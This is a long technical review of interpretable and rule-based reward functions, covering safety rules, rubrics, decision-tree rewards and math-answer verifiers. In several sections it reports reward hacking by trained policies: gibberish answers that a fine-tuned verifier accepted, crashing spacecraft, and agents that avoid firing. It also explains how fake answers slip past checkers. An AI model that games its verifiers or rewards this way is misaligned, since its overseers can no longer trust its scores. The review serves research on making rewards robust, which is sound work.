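The paper also gives hand-set weights as an alternative to the fitted ones: 1 for an ideal reply, ⅓ for one with minor flaws of style, −⅓ for an unacceptable or illogical one and −1 for disallowed content. In an invented example, someone asks how to build a bomb, and the helpfulness model gives 3.0 to working instructions and 1.5 to a brief refusal. If the grader is certain of both classes, the totals are 2.0 for the instructions and 2.5 for the refusal. The refusal leads by only half a point, so the penalty is 0.5. With weights ten times as large, the totals are −7 and 11.5.

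The scale of the weights mattered in training. The policy wrote its hard refusals in the ideal style only 2.9% of the time with the small hand-set weights, compared with 67.5% with weights ten times as large and 76.7% with fitted weights. It also generally refused more harmless requests with hand-set weights than with fitted ones, though hand-set weights could make it safer.

### Safety scores against human feedback

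The main comparison is between three policies. The first learned from helpfulness data alone. The second also learned from safety ratings by experienced annotators, who scored four replies to each safety prompt. The third used the rules. For the first three columns below, researchers judged replies to 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for refusal, without knowing which policy wrote each reply. For the last column, the grader's propositions were used to judge replies to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

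| Training | Free of disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 score | WildChat, free of disallowed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, and the policy trained on rules has the highest. But F1 counts a needless refusal and a dangerous answer as equally bad, and even the helpfulness-only policy scores higher on it than the policy trained on human ratings. On WildChat, the policy trained on rules produced disallowed content in 4.0% of its replies, compared with 0.2% for the one trained on human ratings. With two other automatic classifiers, the ratio was about four to one. A developer who thinks one set of bomb instructions is worse than a dozen needless refusals could reasonably prefer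 the human ratings.

The human baseline's weaker results were also partly due to its data. Its first version refused every harmless request in the test set, because only a third of the harmless training prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The researchers noticed this only after reinforcement learning. They repaired the data by swapping in stock refusals, and the figures above are for the repaired version. The rules avoid this problem because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one. Further work on the human data might have closed more of the gap.

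In one variant, Mu and colleagues removed the neural reward model's score for safety prompts and used only the weighted sum. In medium-sized policies, this lowered the F1 score on the automatic evaluation from 94.1 to 92.7. The rules were nearly enough for deciding how to refuse, but the neural model still scored all other prompts, so the result doesn't show that rules could train a whole chatbot.

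The grader, on the other hand, had to be large. Four sizes of grader gave the following results, the first on hand-labelled replies and the second on harmless requests:

| Grader | Propositions judged correctly | Worse reply ranked above the ideal one |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Large (comparable in size to GPT-4) | 93.6% | 1.5% |

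The researchers also used the hand-labelled replies to tune the grader's prompts, so 93.6% may be slightly too high. The weighted sum has the same form in every row, and almost all of the skill is in the grader. The reward is simple only in that it has few fitted parameters; it still takes considerable compute to run and cannot be read in full.

### Where the weights come from

Grading every reply on ten or twenty questions is slow. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, avoid this by training one network to predict all the grades. Llama 3 70B first rated about 70,000 pairs of replies on ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race or gender. A network with 8 billion parameters then learned to give ten scores at once. The reward is again a weighted sum, but the method, called ENCORE, doesn't fit the weights to human preferences.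 It calculates them from how spread out the ratings for each rule are:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

$H_k$ is the entropy of rule *k*'s ratings. It is low when most replies get the same few ratings and high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale. A rule with an entropy of 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of one with an entropy of 2. The formula favors low-entropy rules because the rules with the highest entropy were the worst at picking the reply that people preferred. The correlations between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.84 to −0.96 across the two data sets and their combination.

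On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights that a small network chose for each reply. A standard single-score model that started from the same network weights scored 82.7%. Splitting the score into named rules therefore seems to have improved accuracy here. Most of the extra gain from the entropy formula comes from one of the five groups of test prompts, where the score rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. All of these figures measure accuracy on a fixed test set, and Li and colleagues didn't train a policy.

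Their theoretical argument is weaker than their observation. They prove that a rule which doesn't rate better replies higher would get almost no weight in ordinary training, and they treat high entropy as the sign of such a rule. But a perfect rule could also have high entropy if it spread its ratings evenly, with good replies at the top and bad ones at the bottom. A rule that gave every reply the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, even though it would provide no information about which replies are better. It wouldn't change the ranking, because it would add the same amount to every reply. The formula probably works because of how language models rate replies by these particular rules, and a developer with different rules would have to check that it still works.

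A drawback of fixed weights is that they are the same for a joke and a medical question. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) let the weights vary with the prompt. Their model scores ten named concepts, including correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety, and a second network uses the prompt to set the weight of each. The ten scores are called a "bottleneck" because information about the reply can reach the reward only through them. A person can inspect the weights for any single prompt, but no single list of weights applies to every prompt.

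Most of the study concerns which concept labels to buy, since labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive. In the experiment, GPT-4o supplied the labels. Choosing the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most made the concept scores accurate faster than choosing at random, while accuracy at predicting the preferred reply stayed about the same under every strategy. Laguna and colleagues present this as a way to save on labels without making preference predictions less accurate. For anyone auditing such a model, it also means that accurate preference predictions don't show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after, because two models can predict preferences equally well even if the "honesty" score in one matches honesty less closely.

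### Writing down what a neural reward model prefers

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language-model judge reads before it compares or scores replies. When developers use the judge's verdict as the reward, the judge can combine the criteria itself, with or without explicit weights. Rubrics are easy to read and edit, but the people who write them usually have only a small set of human preferences to check them against, whereas a neural reward model can learn from millions.

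Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, an OpenAI post from March 2026, try to get the benefits of both by searching for a rubric that reproduces an existing reward model's preferences. Their method, ARGO, is itself a form of reinforcement learning:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. A fixed judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of replies, and the rubric's score depends on how closely the judge's probabilities match those of the reward model.
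3. Training makes the writer more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics.
4. The results of earlier attempts go into the writer's next prompt.

The researchers applied ARGO to two chat reward models, one based on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first model's rubric put usable content, such as code or lists, above accuracy. Such content was "highly valued even if" it had "minor inaccuracies". The rubric also favoured replies that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The experts' rubric gave more weight to accuracy and to following instructions exactly. A third reward model, which compares web pages, preferred a better-looking page even though its buttons didn't work.

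For the ordinary users, rubrics that ARGO fitted to the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' own labels. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in individual judgements and so gives the search cleaner labels to fit. That is plausible, but they don't specify whether both figures use the same test labels. If the 64% is agreement with raw user labels, some of the gap comes from noise in those test labels.

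At 76% accuracy, the rubric doesn't match the reward model's preference on roughly one pair in four. It therefore summarizes the reward model's broad preferences well but can't be relied on to capture unusual ones. A policy in training could learn to exploit the reward model through replies that the rubric gets wrong.

As the experts' rubrics became more accurate during the search, a person could check less of the calculation by hand. Early rubrics had rigid caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for a reply with an invented citation. Later ones had percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The most accurate ones dropped most of the weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

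A readable rubric would be most useful if developers could delete an unwanted preference and train a policy on the rest. At the time of the post, the researchers had not trained any policies on edited rubrics, and they were unsure whether the edits would carry over to a policy's behaviour.

### How far a person can audit the sum

The last step of a question-based reward is auditable in the strict sense. If the factuality score in the Mona Lisa example rises by 1 and the other scores don't change, the reward rises by exactly 0.187. But that weight is not a reliable measure of how much factuality matters.

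Go and colleagues publish all fourteen weights for both graders and consider their order generally consistent apart from a few features, but those exceptions are large. Helpfulness has the highest weight with GPT-3.5 (0.246) but ranks ninth with Flan-T5 (0.037). Readability ranks fourth with GPT-3.5 and last with Flan-T5, where its weight is negative. The rank correlation between the two lists works out to only about 0.27. Relevance also has a negative weight with Flan-T5, which, taken literally, means that more relevant replies get lower rewards.

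The likely explanation is that the features overlap. A reply that scores well for detail usually scores well for helpfulness, so the regression can put the weight on either. This is why the helpfulness question could win 70.7% of comparisons on its own with Flan-T5 and still get a weight close to zero in the full model. To predict what a policy will do, a person would have to know how the scores move together. Go and colleagues partly addressed this by tracking each feature as they picked from more and more replies. Detail and attention to context rose much more than readability, so a developer could at least see which scores the optimisation was raising.

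The scores can also be wrong in ways that the weights don't reveal. Reply B gets both the painter and the century of the Mona Lisa wrong, yet GPT-3.5 gave it a factuality score of 0.278, which is above the average for the training replies, and the same high score for detail as the correct reply. A reader who already knows about the Mona Lisa can spot the mistake in the table, which is an advantage over a single unexplained number. But the table doesn't show what other errors the grader would mistake for facts.

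A popular way to look inside the network that produces the scores is linear attribution, which Nadaf (2026) tested in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining neural reward models. The internal state that the linear head takes as input is a sum of contributions from the network's layers, so linear attribution can divide the reward exactly among 64 components. A causal test instead replaces one component's activations on the preferred reply with those from the rejected reply, runs the rest of the network again, and measures how much the reward changes.

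The two methods disagreed badly. In one example from Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model, attribution gave the most credit to a component in the last layer (5.60 points of reward), but replacing a component in the first layer changed the reward most (30.31 points). Rank correlations between the methods averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM, another 8-billion-parameter model. Later parts of a network can compensate for a missing contribution, and early parts affect everything after them, so a component's share of the final sum poorly predicts how the reward would change without it.

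These averages rest on very little data, with one pair of replies for each of three qualities in each model. Individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. Nadaf also did not test reward models that put separate questions to a grader, where changing one score changes the reward in proportion to its weight. ArmoRM is closer to that design, since it scores 19 named objectives and weights them according to the prompt, but the library's default analysis uses the average of the 19. The result does count against trusting a breakdown of a neural network's score merely because the parts add up to the right total.

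Sparse autoencoders offer another way to get a sum with readable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. The reward is then approximately

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

where $f_i$ is how active feature *i* is, $d_i$ is its direction in the activations and *w* is the reward model's own weight vector. A reward model built on such features needs no list of questions in advance. Instead, people work out what each feature means afterwards, from the texts that activate it most, so the names are guesses and the sum may omit part of the original reward. Nadaf's library can calculate these weights, but whether a small number of features accounts for most of the reward was still on the list of experiments to run.

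A policy can affect the grader's scores only by changing its text, and a single change can move a dozen scores at once through a network whose workings nobody has deciphered. Finding out what else would score well therefore means testing texts on the grader. The 518 replies that Mu and colleagues labelled by hand are a sensible version of that check, but a language model wrote them to order before training began. The replies that most need checking are the ones a policy writes after long training to score well on the grader.

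## Decision trees as reward functions in control tasks

In simulated driving or flying, a reward function can be fully readable because its inputs are measurements such as speed, distance and angle, which don't have to come from a language model. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used people's comparisons to learn reward functions in the form of decision trees. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined the method and tested it against neural networks.

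### Growing a tree from comparisons

The data are pairs of *trajectories*, each a step-by-step record of one attempt at a task, with a note of which attempt was better. A comparison covers a whole attempt, but the agent needs a reward for every step. Bewley and colleagues get from one to the other in four stages:

1. They fit a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons, which gives each trajectory an estimated return, meaning its total reward.
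2. They divide each return evenly over the trajectory's steps. Each leaf of the tree covers a region of possible situations, and its reward is the average value of all the steps that fall in that region.
3. They start with a single leaf and repeatedly add the split, on one feature at one threshold, that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. A tie counts as wrong.
4. They prune the tree by removing splits, with a penalty on each remaining leaf much like the one CORELS puts on each rule.

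In an invented example, a pilot chases another aircraft in three flights of 20 steps each. Flight A is better than flight B, which is better than flight C.

| Flight | Estimated return | Steps below altitude 50 | Higher steps, closer than 60 | Higher steps, 60 or further | Total from the finished tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 26 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 22 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

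With one leaf, every step earns 1 and all three flights tie. A split at altitude 50 gives 0 below and 1.2 above, so A and B both earn 24 and C earns 12. Only the comparison between A and B is still wrong, and a second split, on distance, fixes it:

```
if altitude is below 50, reward 0
else if distance is below 60, reward 1.4
else reward 1.0
```

Dividing the return evenly is crude, because a clumsy moment in a good flight gets the same credit as the rest of the flight. Bewley and Lecue found even division more robust than the more sophisticated schemes they tried, but it also caused one of their failures.

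### The comparison with neural networks

Bewley and colleagues used three simulated aircraft tasks. In Follow, the agent turns to fly in formation with another aircraft; in Chase, it pursues one that turns at random; and in Land, it approaches a runway. With advice from engineers, the researchers defined 30 features, including distance, closing speed, altitude and roll angle. A hidden formula for each task, called the oracle, compared the flights rather than pilots doing so. Each run used 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights. After every flight, the oracle compared it with earlier ones, the researchers regrew the tree from scratch, and the agent used the new tree to plan its next flight.

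They measured regret on a scale where 0 means flying as well as an agent with direct access to the hidden formula, and 1 means flying no better than at random. These are the medians of ten runs:

| Reward function | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, three layers of 256 units | 0.000 | −0.030 | 0.014 |
| Tree, splits chosen by comparisons | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Tree, splits chosen by the 2021 method | 0.284 | 0.126 | 0.062 |

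A negative value means the agent did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one. The newer trees had about 20 leaves and did 4 to 12 points out of 100 worse than the neural networks. The gap was largest on Follow, where the hidden formula is a plain weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees lose less when the true reward is more complicated, but three tasks are too few to establish that.

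On the Follow and Land tasks, the newer trees predicted the oracle's comparisons better than the neural networks did, but agents trained with the trees still flew worse. This is likely because the reward is constant within each leaf, so flying a little closer to the target earns no extra reward until the aircraft crosses a threshold. Chat reward models showed a similar mismatch between accuracy and usefulness in training.

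Surprisingly, neither kind of reward function got much worse with only a quarter of the comparisons or a quarter of the flights, and both tolerated oracle error rates of up to around 20%. Neural networks still performed better than decision trees in most of these tests, though their lead usually shrank as the data got worse.

These experiments did not put the trees under heavy optimisation pressure. The agent considered only about 200 candidate plans at each step, and new comparisons kept arriving, so the next tree could correct a flaw the agent had begun to exploit.

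### What people found by reading the trees

In Chase, the hidden formula favours a distance of 20 and subtracts 100 whenever the altitude falls below 50. The best tree for this task had 17 leaves. The altitude limit is visible in the tree, and agents using the tree broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The tree also visibly lacks a distance penalty for flying much too close, because its lowest distance threshold is 43.3.

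Bewley and colleagues could also audit the tree by tracing a leaf's reward back to the data. The low-altitude leaf got its reward from 30 steps in four flights. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this leaf and one that entered its neighbour, the oracle preferred the flight that stayed out of the low leaf. Another leaf gave credit for being more than 73 units away from the other aircraft, which made little sense. They traced that reward to a single step of one good flight.

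Agents exploited a bad tree even though it was readable. Bewley and Lecue had 62 people compare recorded attempts at four simpler tasks, and used about 600 comparisons per task, roughly an hour of work. The resulting trees worked well for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed for a maze and for a car that had to drive to a goal. In the car task, one late episode scored in the top tenth on the learned reward even though the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

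The reason was visible in the tree, which rewarded reaching the goal but also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving forward to a goal in front of it. People preferred those recordings because the car reached the goal, but dividing credit evenly also rewarded being in the corridor.

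Another failure looks like overoptimisation. One person gave feedback on the spacecraft task while the agent was learning, and Bewley and Lecue stopped updating the tree after 100 episodes. The agent kept its high score on the learned reward, but its true performance gradually fell. The tree gave a high reward for being near the ground at any speed, so the spacecraft crashed. In a second run, the researchers spread the same amount of feedback over more of training. The new tree penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and the landings became soft.

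In both failures, the tasks' standard scores or the agent's odd behaviour would have revealed that something was wrong, and the tree showed what it was. Better-timed feedback fixed the spacecraft failure. Nobody deleted a bad rule and retrained the agent, although a readable reward should make that easy.

### Soft and hard outputs

Trees like these need a list of named inputs. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, tried to do without one. In their trees, each split is gradual and has adjustable weights, so the whole tree can learn from comparisons by the same method as a neural network. A simple split sends an input *x* to the left with probability

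$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where *w* and *b* are learned and β sets how sharp the split is. The *soft* output is the average of all the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The *hard* output is the reward of the most probable leaf alone.

In a tree with one split and two leaves, worth 0 and 1, an agent's progress might raise the probability of the better leaf from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.6. The soft reward would rise at each stage, while the hard reward would stay at 0 until the last stage, when it would become 1. The agent can therefore start learning earlier from the soft reward. But the hard reward is easier to interpret, because a person can trace it to a few decisions, while the soft reward combines the values of every leaf in the tree.

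Kalra and Brown tested both outputs on three kinds of task. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the tree's inputs were the cart's position and the pole's angle. In the grid tasks, the agent walks over images of handwritten digits and earns the value of each digit. The third kind was two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, where the input is four frames of raw video.

| Task and measure | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
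|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, true reward out of 200 | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Digits 0–3, share of the best possible reward | 98.9% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–9, share of the best possible reward | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout, game score | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, game score | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The digit rows use the better of two leaf designs. The Atari rows show the better of two training variants for each output, and average only the middle half of the results so that a few lucky runs don't dominate. Trees kept up with neural networks on the simpler tasks and fell far behind on video. (The neural network's low CartPole score comes from three of the ten runs, in which the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned.)

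Kalra and Brown conclude that agents need finely graded rewards to learn complex tasks, while people need coarse ones to follow the reasoning. This is plausible and fits the finding that chat policies learn slowly when their answers get nearly equal scores, but Kalra and Brown's own evidence is mixed. Hard outputs did better than soft ones on CartPole. On Atari, the soft output did better in three of the four direct comparisons on the measure in the table but in only two on plain averages, and scores varied greatly between runs.

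### Misalignments that inspection exposed

The CartPole tree was trained on comparisons that depended on both the pole's angle and whether the cart stayed on its track. Its splits mostly used the angle, and none captured the track's limits. In the training data, the pole had usually fallen long before the cart reached the edge, so the comparisons contained little information about the edge. Agents still did well from the usual starting position. When Kalra and Brown started the cart near the edge instead, the average score fell to about 8 out of 200 with the tree and 21 with the neural network, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. They call this *silent misalignment* because ordinary tests don't reveal it.

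They could find the flaw by looking at the tree before training any agent, and they count this as an advantage over the neural network. But because there were only two inputs, anyone could have plotted the neural network's reward on a single chart and probably seen the same thing.

The Atari cases are more impressive. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks rather than the moment when the ball hits one, but agents could still score points with this reward. In Beam Rider, one split gave a high reward when the player's ship was about to hit an enemy and no reward once it had. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy is destroyed and when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently treated both flashes as bad. Agents trained on it moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Agents trained on the neural reward did the same, but in that case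 the researchers had no warning of the problem.

### From named measurements to text

The trees became much harder to read when their inputs changed from measurements to pixels. An aircraft tree is a list of rules about altitude and distance. In a tree for images of digits, each split assigns weights to 784 pixels, and people have to interpret a heatmap of those weights. This worked for four digits, but Kalra and Brown found the 15-split tree for ten digits hard to follow. For Atari, each split contains a small neural network, and people guess its meaning from the frames it sends most strongly to either side. Text, like images, lacks the ready-made list of named inputs that the court records have.

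The list of concepts behind human preferences may be shorter than one would expect. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* used sparse autoencoders to look for plain-language concepts, such as whether a response has several paragraphs with headers, in six preference data sets. Between five and ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each. But a policy could exploit whatever this short list misses, and a neural network still has to detect the concepts. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) added four named features (length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt) to a neural reward model's text embeddings. The model scored longer and more positive answers slightly higher, but those factors alone could not explain its decisions.

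Min Li (2025) put a decision tree on top of a language model. A reward model with 27 billion parameters rates two answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A tree at most three splits deep then uses the differences between the ratings to predict which answer people prefer. On the original RewardBench, the combined system scored 95.4, against 94.3 for the reward model it was built from. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 94.5, against 93.1. These gains may not come from the tree, because Li also retrained the last layer of each reward model on new human ratings.

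The trees were more clearly useful for comparing judges. When Li fitted one tree to people's choices and another to GPT-4o's, both split first on helpfulness and then on correctness. The tree for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B split first on verbosity, a bias developers would want to know about before using that model as a judge.

As a reward, Li's tree has the same limits as a sum of a grader's answers. Like the aircraft trees, it also gives the same output for every input that reaches a given leaf. With three levels of splits, it has at most eight different outputs. If a developer scored a policy's answers by comparing each with a fixed reference answer, many would tie, and the policy would have little to learn from in reinforcement learning. Li tested the trees only on fixed pairs of answers, where this doesn't matter.

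## Rule-based and model-based checkers of mathematical answers

Many mathematics questions have a known final answer, so a reward function can score the policy's response solely by whether its final answer matches the known one. Researchers call this kind of reward function a *verifier*. A rule-based verifier compares the two answers using code, and a model-based verifier uses a language model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used written rules to reward the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one or, for programming problems, whether the code passes a set of test cases. The format reward goes to responses that put their reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit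 them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

The rules kept working under heavy optimisation. R1-Zero, the version trained on these two rewards alone, ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5 million in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

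DeepSeek doesn't report testing a neural checker on the same problems, though. Its example of reward hacking involves a reward model for general helpfulness, whose scores rose while the policy got worse at programming problems. That reward model had no correct answer to compare with, so its task was harder than a verifier's. DeepSeek used neural models for work that the rules couldn't do. Reward models scored responses to writing and other general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. DeepSeek also used a language model to compare some answers with known ones when selecting examples for supervised training.

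### What written rules miss

Huang and colleagues, whose policy learned to get past a checker with gibberish, ran the comparison that DeepSeek left out. For a first, static test, they collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics data sets, and GPT-4o marked whether each one matched the known correct answer. On a sample of 1,000, its marks agreed closely with those of two people.

Huang and colleagues then ran three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. All three had a precision of about 99% or higher, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly right. Recall was lower. The simplest verifier, which mostly compares strings of characters, recognised 86% of right answers on average and 78% on Skywork-OR1, a hard data set. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, recognised 92% and 93% on average, and 86% and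 88% on Skywork-OR1.

Some of the rejected answers were correct but written in a different form from the known answer. In one case, the known answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the known answer used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from *n*, and the model wrote out the equivalent formula. A programmer can add a rule for each of these cases, but the rules will never cover every way to write the same answer.

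Rule-based verifiers also miss more right answers as the model they grade gets stronger. One of the better verifiers recognised an average of 92% of right answers from two reasoning models and did much better on answers from weaker models. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are often long expressions that the rules fail to match. On a mixed set of questions from fields such as physics and finance, the three verifiers recognised only 35% to 58% of right answers.

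Precision may not stay near 99% on harder material either. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. They took 200 cases in which a rule-based verifier and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, 100 in each direction, and asked people which was right. Two annotators agreed with each other on 168 cases, and o3 was right in 94% of these. The annotators judged 93 of the 168 answers to be wrong. Since o3 made 10 mistakes, the rule-based verifier must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often the verifier accepts wrong answers in general.

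### Asking a language model about the rejected answers

A *hybrid* verifier accepts any answer that passes the rules and sends the rest to a language model. This design suits rules that are nearly always right when they accept an answer but often wrong when they reject one. In the static test, about one in six rejected answers was right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes a much larger audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were right.

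Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model as the language-model verifier. On its own, it was less accurate than the rules, partly because small models tend to overthink easy cases. When it was run after the rules on DeepscaleR, the data set for the main training runs, it raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%.

They then trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against each verifier. Before training, the policy averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with rules alone raised the average to 55.0, and training with the hybrid raised it to 57.3 but took about 26% more time. The gap didn't close with more training. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from another group, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that saw only the rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points.

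Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to make it a better verifier. They had it judge answers to 1,000 further questions and trained it on about 20,000 of the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, so by the static test it was clearly better than the original model at checking those answers.

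Training appeared normal for about 450 iterations, and then the reward rose sharply. To check the reward, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at regular points, and by that measure the policy was getting worse. It had begun to submit meaningless text, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted as correct. The policy's best average score was 55.6, barely above the result for rules alone, and its performance later collapsed.

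Rules alone also produced better results than the fine-tuned verifier on two other data sets. On Skywork-OR1, the policy scored 55.5 when trained with the fine-tuned verifier and 58.7 with rules alone. On the mixed science questions, it scored 35.9 with the fine-tuned verifier and 41.4 with rules. It had started at 36.4, so training with the fine-tuned verifier made it slightly worse.

This is a real case of the reversal from the invented example with a written rule and a neural checker, but narrower than it may seem. The table includes two verifiers from other developers, general-verifier and xVerify. Precision and recall cover only answers that the rules had rejected. The fourth column comes from a separate test with answers designed to fool a verifier.

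| Model behind the rules | Precision | Recall | Fake answers accepted | Best benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, as released | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | 57.0 |
| xVerify, 3B | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | – |

General-verifier was the most accurate verifier, and the policy did well with it, reaching 60.6 on Skywork-OR1, the best result there. So higher accuracy doesn't make a verifier easier to exploit, but it couldn't be used to predict which of two versions of the same small model would be exploited. The static difference between those two versions also had little effect, because the rules had already dealt with most answers. On DeepscaleR, the hybrid's recall was 96.8% with one and 97.3% with the other.

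### How a rare mistake takes over

As in the invented example, the static test contained only genuine attempts to answer, so it could not have revealed the problem. The fine-tuning data also contained only genuine attempts, so the small model had little chance to learn to reject text that wasn't an answer.

The training algorithm can turn a rare mistake like this into a habit. Group relative policy optimisation gives each answer an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

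$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer *i*, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over the answers to the same question, and *s* is their standard deviation. Huang and colleagues used eight answers per question. Suppose a question is too hard for the policy, and seven honest attempts fail but the verifier accepts a junk eighth answer. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the junk gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest attempt gets about −0.4. On an easier question where four honest attempts pass and the junk fails, the junk gets −1. The policy therefore learns from hard questions to submit junk, even if the verifier usually rejects it.

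Luck probably also affects whether a policy learns to exploit a checker. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 12.3% of the fake answers in the separate test, yet no policy exploited it in training. One of the two kinds of meaningless text that worked against the fine-tuned version fooled the original more often (20.8% against 10.6%). Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. The policy may also, by chance, not have tried the right text often enough. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained ten policies against the same language-model judge with different random seeds, and five collapsed.

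### Bare verdicts and larger models

The separate test used 471 questions and 13 kinds of fake answer. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict did much worse than xVerify, which gives only the verdict. Even the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, accepted 0.1% of the fake answers.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, when a verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, a misleading answer can steer that reasoning towards the wrong conclusion. A verifier that outputs only a verdict avoids this because it writes no reasoning. Second, every training example teaches the verdict-only verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas a model that learns to write whole explanations can pick up stylistic habits unrelated to correctness.

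Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either. The xVerify models also came from a different developer with different training data, which may have included more odd answers. A cleaner test would train two copies of one network on the same examples, one to explain its verdicts and the other to give only verdicts.

The robustness carried over to training. With the 3-billion-parameter xVerify model as a second check after the rules, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks up to step 550. The policy scored 21.7% on the AIME, against 15.3% with rules alone and 20.4% with the hybrid that used the original DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues report only the AIME for this run, so it isn't clear how the policy did on the other benchmarks.

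Larger models were harder to fool, but not reliably. These are the average shares of fake answers that three families of reasoning verifiers accepted:

| Parameters | Qwen2.5, general | Qwen2.5, mathematics | DeepSeek, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.2% | 23.7% | 12.3% |
| 7 billion | 3.7% | 22.8% | 8.6% |
| 14 billion | 2.2% | – | 1.6% |
| 32 billion | 2.6% | – | 1.8% |
| 72 billion | 1.2% | 12.0% | – |

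The type of model mattered as much as its size. The 72-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted about twice as many fakes as the 1.5-billion-parameter general model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that using a stronger judge to apply a rubric reduced exploitation but did not end it.

xVerify takes less compute to run than a verifier that writes out its reasoning, but it is not simple in the sense that matters for auditing. It is still a neural network with up to 3 billion parameters, and nobody can inspect it and predict which answers it would accept. xVerify did not fail as the other neural verifiers did, so simplicity alone does not explain the outcome.

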